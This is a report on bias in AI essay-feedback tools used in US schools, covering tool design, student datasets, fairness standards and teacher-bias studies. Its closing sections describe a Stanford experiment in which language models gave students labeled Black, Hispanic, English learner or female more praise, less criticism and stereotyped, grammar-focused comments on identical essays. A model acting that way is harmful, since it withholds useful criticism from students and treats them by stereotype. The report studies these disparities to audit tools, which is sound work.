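# Automated essay feedback and unequal treatment of students by race, sex, language status and disability

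## What automated essay feedback is and how it can differ between students

Automated essay feedback consists of written comments that software makes on a student's essay, with or without a score. Comments may include spelling corrections, requests for more evidence or praise for an opening line. Automated essay scoring is an older and narrower task, in which software gives the essay a number meant to match a trained human rater's score. Schools use both, often in a single product, mainly because commenting on hundreds of drafts is one of a teacher's slowest jobs.

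Two students who hand in equally good essays may get different automated feedback because of their race, sex, disability or status as English learners (students whom a US school has formally identified as needing support in English). For example, one student may be told that the essay needs a counterargument while the other is told only to capitalize "I", and neither sees the other's comments. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, notes that such differences are hard to spot in a single piece of feedback but plain across hundreds of essays. Judging a tool therefore takes systematic testing, which US schools have an added reason to want because they have legal duties not to discriminate.

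### Three kinds of tool

The oldest tools are scoring engines. Their designers choose features a computer can count, such as the length of the essay, the rarity of its words and the number of grammatical errors. They then fit a formula that weights these counts so that the total comes close to the scores human raters gave a sample of essays. *Automated Essay Scoring in Argumentative Writing* (Hicke, 2023) traces these engines from Ellis Page's Project Essay Grader, which dates from the 1960s, to e-rater, the engine of the testing company ETS. Most scoring software gives one overall score because, according to Hicke, most collections of scored essays contain only overall scores to learn from.

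Later tools don't use hand-picked features. Developers take a language model, show it thousands of essays with their human scores, and adjust the model until its outputs approach those scores. *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) does this with DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019. *Cyborg Data* (2025) does it with a model that generates text. Each of its training examples consists of a scoring rubric, a student's essay and a reply that contains the score. A model trained this way learns to score essays as the human raters did, so any unfairness in their scores can pass into the software.

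The newest tools use a general large language model, a program that is trained on large amounts of text and writes replies to written instructions. They don't need thousands of scored essays first. The instructions and information given to the model are called a prompt. The starting prompt in *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) begins "You are a middle school English Language Arts teacher" and asks for comments that address the student's needs and help with revision. The model returns a list of excerpts from the essay, each with a comment. Models can also be prompted to score essays. In *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a rubric, one sample essay for each score from 1 to 6, and the percentage of essays that earn each score.

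A teacher or a piece of software can include any fact about a student in a language model's prompt, whereas a conventional feature-counting engine has no input for such facts. This difference is much of the reason why the move to language models has reopened the question of bias.

### One essay, from the assignment to the comments

Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the nonprofit Khan Academy, includes a Writing Coach. The teacher starts by choosing or writing an assignment. According to Khan Academy's *How do I create and assign a Writing Coach assignment?*, the teacher sets a title, an assignment type, a grade level, an essay type, a target word count, the question and instructions, the dates, and the students who will receive the assignment. The list has no field for race, language or disability.

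Khan Academy's *What will my students see when completing a Writing Coach assignment?* describes the five stages the student then works through. The student reads the assignment, fills in an outline and writes a draft, and can ask Khanmigo questions along the way. The software next checks whether the draft is complete, and sends the student back to writing if it is too short or lacks a major section. Once the draft passes, comments appear in four groups, in a fixed order: thesis and focus, evidence and reasoning, structure and organization, and language. The student revises after each group before moving to the next.

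Because the order is fixed, every student who finishes gets a round of comments on the argument before any round on language. This should make it less likely that some students get only spelling corrections, but it does not determine how demanding the comments in each round are.

The instructions box is a weaker point because it takes free text. A teacher who makes a separate version of the assignment for English learners could easily mention there that it is for them. Khanmigo answers students' questions about the assignment, so that text presumably reaches the model. The teacher also sees an originality flag if a student pastes more than 15 words into the draft from anywhere but the outline. A student with a disability who dictates into other software and pastes the result would trigger the flag without having done anything dishonest.

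Khan Academy tells parents that it does not share students' names or personal information with the companies that provide its language models. By that account, the model works from the assignment and the student's own words.

### Three routes to unequal treatment

The simplest way feedback can come to differ between students is that someone tells the tool which group a student belongs to. For example, a teacher adds "this student has a learning disability" to the prompt, and the comments become simpler and less demanding. Tan and colleagues at Stanford University tested this kind of disclosure. Few teachers would type in a student's race, as The Hechinger Report acknowledges, but they would not need to if the tool were part of a learning platform that already holds the student's records. Tan and colleagues raise the same possibility for prior achievement, learning needs and demographic data.

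Teachers can also personalize feedback without telling the program what group a student belongs to. Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas, told Education Week that she leaves out context about specific students and instead gives the program her rubric and a skill goal. *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race* (Sparks, 2026) gives the example of a goal that a student who usually writes one to three sentences should grow to four or five.

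The tool may also infer a student's group when nobody has stated it. *For example, a model might correct more English grammar in an essay with the name Juan at the top than it would if the name were Emily.* Deleting the name only partly helps, because the writing itself may contain clues. Earlier research found that the linguistic features of essays differ by the writer's gender and first language. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) examines whether a language model can infer gender and first language from the essay alone.

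Finally, a tool can work less well on one group's writing without identifying the group. For example, a scoring model might treat frequent misspellings as a sign of weak reasoning and give too low a score to a well-argued essay by a student with dyslexia. Removing facts about the student from the prompt can't fix this, because the problem is in how the tool processes the text. All three kinds of software can have this problem, including the old feature-counting engines. One specific concern with language models is that they favour standard academic English over other varieties.

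Each route needs its own test. A counterfactual test changes one fact about the student, keeps the essay the same and compares the outputs. It can detect a tool that reacts to a label or a name, but not one that misjudges a whole style of writing, because the writing never changes.

### What the products know about the student

Product documents show how a given tool's feedback could differ between students, though they rarely discuss these differences directly. Companies write the documents to answer questions about privacy.

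MagicSchool sells a large set of AI tools for teachers and students. Its *Notice of Magic School’s Practices Relating to Children’s Online Privacy* lists the data collected from students under 13. This includes the student's name, everything the student types, and technical data about the device and its use. Where the school uses its own login system, it also includes an email address, grade level and school ID. Race, language status and disability are not listed as account data. The company says that its AI providers keep none of this material after producing the output, but a student's name can still affect that output.

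Brisk is a tool for making teaching materials and commenting on student work. Its data practices are clearest in a contract its maker signed with an Oregon education service district in August 2024. The contract is a copy of Access 4 Learning's *Standard Student Data Privacy Agreement* (2024), a template for school districts and software companies. The template includes a schedule on which the company must mark every kind of data its product collects, with separate boxes for gender, race or ethnicity, native language, English-learner status, disability and special-education services. A school can therefore check the completed schedule in its own contract to see whether a product receives this information. Brisk's entry includes the version history of the Google Docs that students edit.

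Another clause in the template forbids companies to build profiles of students for outside purposes but expressly allows them to use student data for "adaptive learning or customized student learning". MagicSchool's notice similarly bans profiling except where an educational service strictly requires it. Personalized feedback is arguably such a service. A company can keep all its privacy promises and still run a tool that comments differently on the same essay depending on who wrote it.

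Some products made only for marking remove more identifying information. CoGrader, which uses models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, says it sends them the assignment questions, the rubric and the student's answers, without names or ID numbers. EssayGrader's *What Is “Grading Data” and How Is It Used?* describes a similar process with OpenAI and instructs users not to include legally protected personal information in essays. These measures keep the roster and the name field from the model, but an essay can still reveal a student's background, for example if she writes about her family's move from Guatemala. They also don't correct a model that handles some styles of writing badly.

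### How many teachers use them

Reported rates of AI use in schools are high. THE Journal's *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* (2026) bases its figure on a poll of 11,500 educators worldwide by TPT, a marketplace for teaching materials. American Institutes for Research's *Teaching With AI* (2026) describes a single district where 94% of educators use AI in some capacity, but where grading and feedback are among the less common uses, well behind lesson planning.

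The polling company Ipsos surveyed 545 US teachers between April 27 and May 5, 2026, for its *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026). It found that 62% had used AI for their work. Of those, 15% had used it to grade student work or give written feedback on it, or about 9% of all teachers.

That 9% is a rough estimate of how many teachers use automated essay feedback. It is too high in that it includes teachers who use AI to grade science quizzes. It may also miss teachers who assign Writing Coach to students but don't use it themselves, because the question was about teachers' own use of AI. In the same survey, 21% of teachers said their school provides AI software for students, and 44% said it does so for teachers. Use also varies by grade. Stanford SCALE's *How Highly Active K-12 Educators Are Using AI Tools Like MagicSchool* finds that teachers in middle and high school, where students write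 most of their essays, use AI mainly for teaching materials, feedback and assessment.

Ipsos did not ask teachers which products they use, so market shares are unclear. Tan and colleagues name Brisk, MagicSchool and Khanmigo as systems that US districts are piloting, and Axios' *AI in education's potential privacy nightmare* (2025) reports that Khan Academy expected Khanmigo to reach a million students. Ash and Senseman's *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* reports that in a Gallup survey of 2,069 public-school teachers in February and March 2026, only 18% had received any formal guidance from administrators on how to use AI tools, so most teachers who try a feedback tool are deciding for themselves what to tell it about their students.

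### The essays behind the research

Comparing groups requires essays that come with information about the students who wrote them, and for years researchers had almost none. The standard collection was ASAP, a set of essays from grades 7 to 10 from a 2012 competition, the Automated Student Assessment Prize. *Review of feedback in Automated Essay Scoring* (2023) cites a count in which more than 90% of earlier scoring studies used it. ASAP contains essays and scores but no information about the students, so most of the older research on the accuracy of scoring software could not have detected a difference between groups.

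The PERSUADE collection holds 25,996 argumentative essays of at least 150 words, written by US students in grades 6 to 12 for 15 assignments. Trained raters scored them from 1 to 6 on a rubric from the SAT, the US college admission test. The collection records sex, race or ethnicity, economic status, English-learner status and disability, though not for every assignment. *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (2024) found only one other public collection with such data, ELLIPSE, which is about a fifth the size of PERSUADE. Many studies, including the Stanford one, use PERSUADE because so few collections have this data.

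ASAP 2.0, the successor to ASAP, is a different set of about 24,000 argumentative essays from US middle and high schools. It again includes human scores from 1 to 6, along with data on race or ethnicity, sex, English-learner status, disability and economic disadvantage. Its makers, who include several of Burleigh and colleagues, also hold back roughly 5,200 essays for evaluation, because a language model's training data may include public essays and their scores. Testing the model on those essays would then make it look more accurate than it is.

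Both collections contain argumentative writing by American teenagers, so findings may not carry over to stories, lab reports or the work of nine-year-olds. They also include human scores but no teachers' comments. Researchers can therefore check whether software scores an essay as a person did, but to study its comments they have to compare what it writes under one condition with what it writes under another.

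### How old the tested models are

The main studies tested models that are now well behind the newest ones. Burleigh and colleagues (March 2025) tested GPT-4o. Tan and colleagues (spring 2026) tested GPT-4o, the older GPT-3.5-turbo, and two Meta models, Llama-3.3 70B and Llama-3.1 8B. Sparks noted in June 2026 that the Stanford study did not include ChatGPT 5.5, Meta's Muse Spark or Claude Opus 4.8, a list that was out of date by the end of the year.

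However, classrooms do not necessarily use the newest models. Sparks says that tools such as MagicSchool and School AI are commonly built on the four models the Stanford team tested. AI for Education's *Real Talk About GenAI Applications in Education* reports that Khan Academy used GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini for different tasks. In a 2026 post on Khan Academy's support site, *Update Khanmigo's AI Model*, a user complains that Khanmigo identifies its model as GPT-4.1, but this is weak evidence because chatbots are often wrong about which model they run on. It is not established which models MagicSchool, Brisk and Khanmigo used in late 2026. A company can also switch models without visibly changing the product.

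Tan and colleagues argue that larger or better-designed models will not fix the problem. They cite research in which biased associations persisted across model families and generations, even in systems designed to reduce bias. This is a good reason not to assume that a newer model is free of the problem, but it may not have the same problem to the same degree, because developers change both the training data and the training methods between versions. The older results are most useful as a guide to what to test for in the model a school uses.

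## Deciding which differences in feedback are unfair

Suppose an auditor finds that a tool makes twice as many grammar comments on English learners' essays as on other students' essays. The tool may be stereotyping the English learners, or it may be responding sensibly to essays with twice as many errors. The auditor can't tell which from the count alone, so they have to decide what fair feedback would look like before measuring anything. There are at least four reasonable standards for fair feedback, and a tool can meet one while failing another.

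### Four standards

"Same essay, same feedback" is the easiest standard to state. A tool meets it if the comments on an essay don't depend on who wrote it. Language models rarely write the same comments twice, even from the same prompt, so the auditor collects many outputs and checks whether changing the student's group alters them more than rerunning the tool does. The standard suits race and sex, because neither affects how a paragraph should be revised. But a tool would pass even if it gave everyone useless comments or regularly misread the writing of students with dyslexia.

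The equal accuracy standard deals with the misreading by requiring a tool's comments to be right about equally often for each group. A tool can flag a problem that isn't there or miss one that is. To measure both kinds of error, the auditor needs experts to mark up the essays without knowing who wrote them, and then compares the error rates across groups. But this standard doesn't test whether the comments address an essay's most important problems. A reminder to capitalize "I" is nearly always accurate, yet a student who gets ten such reminders and no comment on her argument has received feedback that will hardly improve her essay.

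A third approach is to fit feedback to a student's documented needs. Feedback may differ between students, and sometimes must, but only where a record shows a need and the difference addresses it. If a student's education plan calls for short instructions, the tool should give her shorter comments than it gives her classmates. It should not give her fewer comments on her reasoning, because nothing in the plan calls for that. A group label is too vague to count as a need, because one English learner may struggle with verb tenses while another has nearly finished the language-support program.

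Equal benefit to learning means that students in every group improve as much from the feedback, in the next draft and preferably in later essays that they write without help. This standard is the closest to the purpose of feedback, but it is by far the hardest to check, because it takes a comparison group and weeks or months of student work. It also leaves open what "equal" means, because if English learners start out behind, equal gains will not narrow the gap. A tool that teaches nobody anything would also meet the standard, so the auditor must check whether students gained at all.

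### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A tool writes ten comments on every essay. A school submits 100 essays by English learners, with their status stated, and 100 essays by other students. Experts count the grammatical errors in all 200 essays and check the tool's grammar comments against them. Each correct comment points to one error. An auditor then resubmits the English learners' essays without stating the students' status.

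| Invented data | Grammar comments, out of 1,000 | Correct grammar comments | Real grammatical errors | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English learners, status given | 600 | 570 | 760 | 75% |
| Other students | 300 | 285 | 380 | 75% |
| English learners, status left out | 440 | 418 | 760 | 55% |

Grammar makes up 60% of the comments for English learners and 30% for other students. The tool still passes the test of equal accuracy on grammar, since in both groups 95% of its grammar comments are correct and it catches 75% of the errors. English learners get twice as many grammar comments because their essays contain twice as many grammar errors.

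The same tool fails the "same essay, same feedback" test. Mentioning the students' status raises the number of grammar comments on identical essays from 440 to 600.

The school could fix this by leaving the status out, but the tool would then catch only 55% of English learners' errors, compared with 75% of everyone else's, and would fail the test of equal accuracy.

Because each essay gets ten comments, the 160 extra grammar comments replace 160 comments on other things, such as evidence and structure. If school records name grammar as a current goal for 30 of the 100 English learners, the extra grammar comments fit a documented need for only those 30. The table doesn't show whether replacing those comments helped anyone learn. To find out, the school would have to look at what the students wrote next.

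### Whether feedback should respond to who the student is

Stanford researchers Tan and Phalen, who documented stereotyped feedback, told Fox News, "Our concern is not that feedback should be standardized for every student," and added that good teaching often responds to students' skills, needs and experiences. In their paper, Tan and colleagues suggest that adapting feedback to the student may be preferable to pedagogical "blindness", provided the tool's approach is explicit and someone is accountable for it. They cite research in which learners prefer feedback that shows knowledge of their work, and surveys suggesting that teachers want AI systems to respond to students' identities.

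The argument for ignoring identity is that a group label is poor evidence about an individual, and a tool that receives one may rely on a stereotype. A student's grammatical errors are already visible in her essay. Telling the tool that she is an English learner doesn't make them easier to see, though it may change what its feedback emphasizes. The argument is stronger for race, since a student's race doesn't imply any particular writing need. A rule that the tool must never receive such labels is also easy to check and to explain to a parent.

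However, ignoring identity also has drawbacks. If language models favor standard academic English, as Tan and colleagues report, even comments written without information about the student are not neutral. A school that withholds information about a student's documented disability from the tool may also deprive her of an adjustment she is supposed to get.

Much of this disagreement is about whether information about a student adds anything useful to what is in the essay. Describing a specific need often helps in a way that a group label usually doesn't. "She is practicing how to link evidence to claims; keep each comment under 20 words" is more useful than "she has a learning disability", and it leaves less room for assumptions. It also names no group, and neither do the skill goals that the Texas teacher Katrina Sacurom gives her program. Some students would still welcome examples connected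 to their own communities, which a tool can't offer without information about them. But a tool given only a student's race would have to guess at the connection, which is how stereotypes get into the comments.

Different standards are therefore reasonable for different characteristics. For race and sex, the right default is to give the same feedback on the same essay. For English-learner status and disability, it makes more sense to base feedback on documented need, provided that comments on argument and evidence do not become rarer unless the student's own goals call for it. This condition matters because feedback can fail students by being too kind or too harsh. Tan and Phalen object both to excess praise and to feedback for English learners that was "intensely negative and corrective", because either can deprive students of a chance to revise and grow as writers. Feedback should be equally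 accurate for every group, and equal benefit is worth measuring wherever a school or vendor can afford it.

### What human teachers do

A tool's feedback usually replaces or supplements a teacher's, so it matters how teachers treat the same students. Researchers have studied this mainly by giving people the same piece of writing with different information about its author.

The psychologist Kent Harber began this line of work. In the first study of *Feedback to minorities* (Harber, 1998), white undergraduates commented on essays that they believed a Black or a white fellow student had written, and they were less critical when they thought the writer was Black. *The Feedback Withholding Bias* (Croft, 2011) points out that Harber found this difference only in comments on content, which are a matter of judgment, and not in corrections of mechanics. One plausible reason is that commenters might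 worry about seeming prejudiced if they call an argument weak, but less so if they correct a spelling mistake, which is wrong whoever made it.

In *Students' Race and Teachers' Social Support Affect the Positive Feedback Bias*, Harber, Gorman and colleagues (2012) repeated the test with working teachers. According to Rutgers' *Are Educators Showing a “Positive Bias“ to Minority Students*, the 113 participants were white middle and high school teachers in two districts around New York, one middle-class and white, the other more working-class and racially mixed. The researchers wrote a poor essay, and each teacher commented on it believing that the comments would go to its author, a Black, Latino or white student. Teachers praised more and criticized less when they thought the student was Latino. They did the same when they thought the student was Black, but only if they lacked support from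 colleagues and administrators.

Harber calls this positive feedback bias, which means giving members of a minority group more praise than the same work would otherwise receive. The finding about support at work is less certain than the overall pattern because it relies on small groups. The 113 teachers were divided among three supposed authors, which left fewer than 40 per author on average, and then divided again by level of support. The experiment also used only white teachers and one weak essay, so it doesn't show how teachers of color respond or what happens to a strong essay.

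Croft notes that Harber's early measures combined praise and criticism in a single figure, for example by subtracting negative comments from positive ones. Such a figure can't show whether a teacher added compliments or left out criticism. Croft and Schmader (2012), in *The feedback withholding bias*, measured praise and criticism separately by asking participants to highlight good and bad writing in an essay by a supposedly white or minority student. In Croft's 2011 thesis, which appears to report the same two experiments, the minority author was Aboriginal in one and Black in the other. Participants gave white and minority authors equal amounts of positive feedback. They gave less negative feedback overall to the Black author, but not to the Aboriginal one.

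In both experiments the effect was strongest among people who wanted to avoid prejudice because of outside pressure rather than their own convictions. These people also gave minority authors inflated overall ratings. Croft attributes this to a wish to be consistent after holding back criticism.

Feedback withholding bias means leaving out useful criticism because of the student's group. It is harder to notice than excess praise because the comments that do appear may be good. An audit should therefore count praise and criticism separately. Scientific American's *Useful Feedback, More Than Praise, Helps Students Flourish* similarly says that supportive language can accompany useful feedback but shouldn't replace it.

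Teachers' grades show a different pattern. Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading* describes an experiment in which David Quinn, an education researcher at the University of Southern California, had 1,549 US teachers rate a second-grader's account of his weekend. The account had two versions, identical except that the boy's brother was called Dashawn in one and Connor in the other. On a vague seven-point scale, from far below to far above grade level, about 35% of teachers rated the Connor version at grade level or higher, compared with about 30% for the Dashawn version, a gap of 4.7 percentage points. The gap was about 8 points among white teachers, and the experiment found no evidence of bias among teachers of color.

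The same teachers then used a four-point rubric that described how well the writer recounted an event. About 37% gave each version one of the top two ratings, so the gap disappeared. This is encouraging for anyone who gives a teacher or a tool a clear rubric, but the experiment doesn't prove that clarity closed the gap, because the rubric also had fewer points than the vague scale and always came second. The rubric also covered only one quality of a short text, and the teachers didn't know the child.

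Two European studies did not find grading bias against minority students. *Same work, lower grade?* (van Ewijk, 2010) reports an experiment in the Netherlands in which teachers from the ethnic majority did not grade minority students' work differently, although they reported lower expectations of those students. In Germany, Bredtmann and co-authors compared students' results on anonymously graded tests with ratings by teachers who knew them. Minority students were less far behind in the teachers' ratings than on the tests, which the researchers read as a bias in those students' favor. The German study has the advantage of covering real students and their own teachers, but a teacher's rating may also reflect things that a test doesn't measure, such as participation in class. An experiment avoids this problem by comparing grades for identical work.

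Croft suggests why American teachers might both overpraise a Black student's essay and grade it too low. In the studies that found harsher treatment, evaluators believed that only the researchers would see their judgments. In Harber's studies, they believed that the student would read them. The same teacher could then mark a student down in private and be too gentle in comments the student will read. This explanation is only partial, because the German ratings don't fit it neatly, but it is a good reason to test a tool's scores and comments separately, since a favorable result on one would be little evidence about the other.

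The research that Tan and colleagues cite on students with disabilities and English learners is mostly about lowered expectations. It gives less direct evidence of what teachers write on these students' essays.

### Wise feedback

Too much praise and too much correction both fail students. Psychologists have studied an alternative called wise feedback, which combines honest criticism with a statement that the teacher has high standards and is confident the student can meet them. For example, a teacher might write that the second paragraph gives no evidence for its claim, that she expects evidence for every claim in a finished essay, and that the student's opening shows he can provide it.

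The teaching guide *Wise feedback* summarizes the original experiments by Cohen, Steele and Ross (1999). Black and white college students received criticism either alone or with an added message. When the criticism came alone, Black students were less motivated than white students and rated the evaluator as more biased. When it came with both high standards and an assurance that the student could reach them, Black students responded as positively as white students. This combination worked better than mentioning high standards alone, and better than cushioning the criticism with praise, which is the usual way to soften a comment and also what positive feedback bias produces.

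According to *Tip: Give "Wise" Feedback*, a newsletter post on teaching, Yeager and colleagues found in later experiments (2014) that wise feedback made students more likely to revise an essay in one study and improved their final drafts in another. The effects were generally stronger for African American students. In a third study, at a low-income high school, the researchers taught students to see criticism as a sign of their teachers' high standards and belief in them, and African American students' grades rose.

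These results may not hold everywhere. *Wise feedback and trust in higher education* reports that a test of the same idea with 94 undergraduates did not reproduce the earlier findings. The students' trust was already high, which may have left little for the message to improve, but a sample that small could also miss a real effect.

Getting teachers to write such feedback by asking for it is even harder. Yasemin Copur-Gencturk, Ian Thacker and Joseph Cimpian tested a one-sentence instruction in a study that the University of Southern California announced in October 2026. The study concerned mathematics, so it is only indirect evidence about essays. *What happens when teachers are asked to communicate high expectations?* (Pedro, 2026) describes the design. The researchers asked 963 US teachers for written feedback on the same student work and varied the race and gender of the student in an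 accompanying photograph. In the control half of the design, teachers gave specific feedback as usual. The researchers also told the other teachers to emphasize their high standards and make clear that the student had the potential to meet them.

The instruction improved the feedback in one respect. Teachers who received it mentioned both a strength and a weakness in 38.6% of their feedback, against 26.4% in the control group. But they also commented more on the student as a person. Positive remarks about mathematical ability rose from 2.1% to 8.1%, negative ones from 0.5% to 2.7%, and negative remarks about effort from 0.5% to 2.8%. Negative remarks about ability rose for both Black and white girls, while negative remarks about effort rose significantly for every group except white boys. The instruction made teachers no better at judging whether the mathematics was right, and their suggestions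 were no more tailored to the student.

Evaristo (2026) calls the differences by race and gender small in the university's own announcement, *New study finds that asking teachers to set high expectations*. *Written Feedback as a Window into Teachers' Mindset Beliefs in Elementary Mathematics*, a 2026 conference paper on 541 teachers, likewise found only subtle variation with the race and gender of the photographed student. Even at the increased rate, about one piece of feedback in 37 contained a negative remark about ability. The experiment does not show that these remarks did any harm, because the students were fictitious and nobody measured learning.

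The result is still a warning to developers who add "communicate high expectations" to a tool's instructions, which is much the same one-line remedy. They should compare the comments for each group before and after the change. It is also unclear whether an assurance of confidence means anything when software produces it. A teacher can base hers on months of watching a student work, and *Wise feedback and trust in higher education* stresses that strong relationships matter to how students take criticism. It would be safer to ask a tool for specific criticism and a clear standard, and to leave the assurance to the teacher.

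### If a tool is no more biased than teachers

A vendor might concede that its tool treats groups differently but reply that teachers do too. The reply is relevant because no school can choose perfectly fair feedback, but there is little evidence on whether it is true. Tan and colleagues had four language models, but no teachers, comment on the essays in their study, so their results can't show how models compare with teachers. The experiments on teachers used different texts and measures.

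Even if the two biases were the same size, the tool's could do more harm, because a popular tool affects students in thousands of schools and a teacher affects only those in her own classes. Quinn's results suggest that teachers also differ from one another, so a student who gets easy praise in eighth grade may get the criticism she needs from her ninth-grade teacher. If all her teachers use the same tool, she may miss the same criticism every year.

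It is also harder to find out why a tool wrote what it did than why a teacher did. A parent can ask a teacher why an essay got only compliments. The teacher's answer may be incomplete, but she can reconsider and is responsible for what she wrote. Tan and colleagues report that most platforms don't disclose how they prompt their models or what teaching priorities guide the feedback. Tan and Phalen told Fox News they could "only speculate" about why the models behave this way, because the companies' training procedures are proprietary.

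However, a tool is far easier to test than a teacher. Harber's team had to invent a student and deceive 113 teachers, and got one set of comments from each. An auditor can run the same essay through a tool a thousand times and change one word in the prompt, whereas a teacher would recognize the essay the second time. A tool can also be quicker to correct, because a developer can change the instructions for every user at once. Quinn writes that current forms of anti-bias training have not shown much promise in changing teachers' behavior.

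The second set of arguments is stronger if the school tests the tool for bias. Without testing, the bias continues wherever the tool is used, however easy it would be to correct. A vendor that defends its tool by citing teachers' failings should therefore be able to provide test results for that tool and a record of what it changed in response.

Having a teacher approve each comment only partly replaces such tests. A teacher who tends to go easy on Black students may approve an overly kind comment because it seems appropriate to her. She is more likely to notice the problem if she compares the comments on essays of similar quality by several students.

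## Testing whether feedback changes when the tool is told who the student is

An auditor can run a counterfactual test of essay comments by adding just one sentence to the prompt, such as "The student is female". Testing several hundred essays, rather than one, lets the auditor separate the effect of that sentence from the ordinary randomness of the model's output.

### The Stanford experiment

Tan and colleagues ran the main test of this kind on essay comments, using 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders from the PERSUADE collection, 300 from each of two assignments. In one, students wrote to their principal about whether the school should require community service. In the other, they read an article about the "Face on Mars" and argued that it is a natural landform, against someone who thinks aliens made it.

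In the baseline prompt, the researchers asked for comments that address the student's needs but didn't describe the student. They made 12 other prompts by adding one sentence to it. In some, they gave a race or ethnicity (Black, Hispanic, Asian or White) or a sex. In others, they said that the student has an English-learner or learning-disability designation, exceeds or doesn't meet academic standards, or is or isn't motivated to succeed. They ran all 13 prompts on every essay with GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3.3 70B and Llama-3.1 8B, producing 31,200 sets of comments.

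The researchers compared the comments for Black, Hispanic and Asian students with those for White students, and the comments for girls with those for boys. The study had no contrasting label for English learners or students with learning disabilities, so the researchers compared the comments for these two groups with the baseline, which did not describe the student. Part of the effect of those two labels could therefore come from describing the student at all. The researchers could have measured that part by adding an irrelevant sentence, such as "The student walks to school", to the baseline prompt.

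### Finding the words that differ

There were too many comments to read closely, so the researchers counted words. They adapted a method that Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky used in *Marked Personas* (2023) to find stereotypes in descriptions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote of imaginary people. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn had earlier used the same statistics in *Fightin' Words* (2008) to find the words that set Democratic senators' speeches on abortion apart from Republican senators' speeches.

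Monroe and colleagues show why simpler counts fail when comparing the words two political parties use. Ranking words by the difference in how often each party used them puts "the" and "to" near the top, because very common words can differ by large amounts through chance alone. Ranking by ratio instead favors rare words such as "bankruptcy", which one party happened to say a few times and the other never did.

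Their solution compares the odds of a word in two sets of text, steadies the comparison with some background text (the prior), and divides the result by its uncertainty. Say that a word appears *a* times among the *A* words of the comments written with a label, and *b* times among the *B* words of the comparison comments. The prior acts like *P* extra words of typical text added to both sides. The word's share of those extra words is *p*, which follows from how common the word is in both sets together:

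p = P × (a + b) / (A + B)

The log-odds ratio is then:

d = ln[(a + p) / (A + P − a − p)] − ln[(b + p) / (B + P − b − p)]

Each square bracket holds the odds of the word, meaning its count divided by the count of all other words. A positive *d* means that the word is more typical of the labeled comments. The z-score divides *d* by its approximate standard error:

z = d / √[1/(a + p) + 1/(b + p)]

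In an invented example, "grammar" appears 600 times in 100,000 words of comments for English learners and 400 times in 100,000 words of baseline comments. It makes up 0.5% of the words in the two sets combined, so a prior of 10,000 words adds 50 to each count. The odds are then 650 to 109,350 for English learners and 450 to 109,550 for the baseline, which gives d = 0.37. The standard error is √(1/650 + 1/450), or about 0.061, so z is about 6.0. If the label made no difference, z would fall beyond 1.96 in either direction about 5% of the time and would almost never reach 6.0.

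The word "apostrophe" appears 6 times in the English learners' comments and twice in the others. That three-to-one ratio is far bigger than the ratio for "grammar", but the z-score is only about 1.3. With so few uses, the difference could easily be luck.

Tan and colleagues built the prior from the same comments they were comparing. Statisticians would normally want a prior built from other text, but the choice does little harm here because adding the same pooled text to both sides makes them look more alike. The researchers kept words with a z-score beyond 1.96 and at least 30 uses, then dropped topic words such as "alien", merged near-synonyms, and required each word to be significant for more than one model. The 20 highest-scoring remaining words became the "marked words" for that label.

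In the last step, interpretation, the researchers worked together to sort the words by whether they concern the content of a comment, its judgment of the writing or the way it addresses the student. They settled disagreements by discussion. This is a reasonable way to make sense of a word list, but it doesn't measure how often independent readers would have sorted the words the same way.

### What each label did to the comments

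When the student was labeled an English learner, the comments focused more on spelling, grammar and punctuation. Words such as "spelling", "verb", "tense" and "apostrophe" became more common, while "evidence", "argument", "reasoning" and "counterargument" became less common. A typical comment from GPT-3.5 with the label was "The correct spelling is 'technology'." Without the label, GPT-4o was more likely to write something like "Consider adding more specific examples or evidence to strengthen this claim."

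The learning-disability label made the comments simpler and friendlier. "Easier", "shorter", "let's" and "great" became more common, and "analysis", "reasoning" and "vague" became rarer. One GPT-4o comment written with the label described the opening as a great start and then suggested splitting a sentence for "readers who may struggle with longer sentences". A GPT-3.5 comment written without the label described "item" as vague, suggested "policy" or "initiative" instead, and called for an explanation of how community service makes a neighborhood feel safer. The second comment is more demanding and gives the student more to revise.

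Comments for students labeled Black contained more praise and more references to identity and society. One GPT-4o comment read, "Your personal story is powerful!" A GPT-3.5 comment suggested that the essay discuss how community service could empower "young Black leaders", and one from Llama-3.3 70B recommended drawing on an understanding of "systemic thinking". The words "evidence", "claim" and "unclear" were less common than in comments for students labeled White.

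Tan and colleagues conclude that the comments for Black students, like those for English learners and for Hispanic and Asian students, assumed limited ability in English. For Black students, their word list gives this conclusion little support. "Spelling", "grammar" and "correct" were all less common with the Black label than with the White one, and only "polished" supports it. There is better evidence that criticism of every kind became less prominent. This differs from Harber's early experiment, in which white undergraduates were more lenient about Black writers' content but not about their mechanics.

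The conclusion fits the Hispanic label much better. The words "English", "vocabulary", "verb" and "formal" became more common, as did "family" and "cultural", while "evidence" and "reasoning" became less common. GPT-4o advised one student to capitalize "I" to follow correct English style. It also gave "family responsibilities" as an example of other important things students might have to do.

For students labeled Asian, the marked words included "respect", "academic", "education" and "mindful". GPT-4o gave the same capitalization advice for a different reason, "to show self-respect and attention to detail". Critical words such as "vague", "unclear" and "confusing" were less common than in feedback for students labeled White, as were "evidence" and "counterargument".

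White students got more comments on evidence and structure. One received feedback from GPT-3.5 to avoid the first person and concentrate on facts. This may not be better advice, because the community-service assignment is to write a letter supported by examples, and a student's own experience of volunteering might be the best example she has.

Feedback was warmer and referred more to feelings when the student was labeled female. Llama-3.1 8B wrote, "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!", and GPT-3.5 described how volunteering benefits "girls like us". Students labeled male were more likely to be asked for evidence, examples and reasons.

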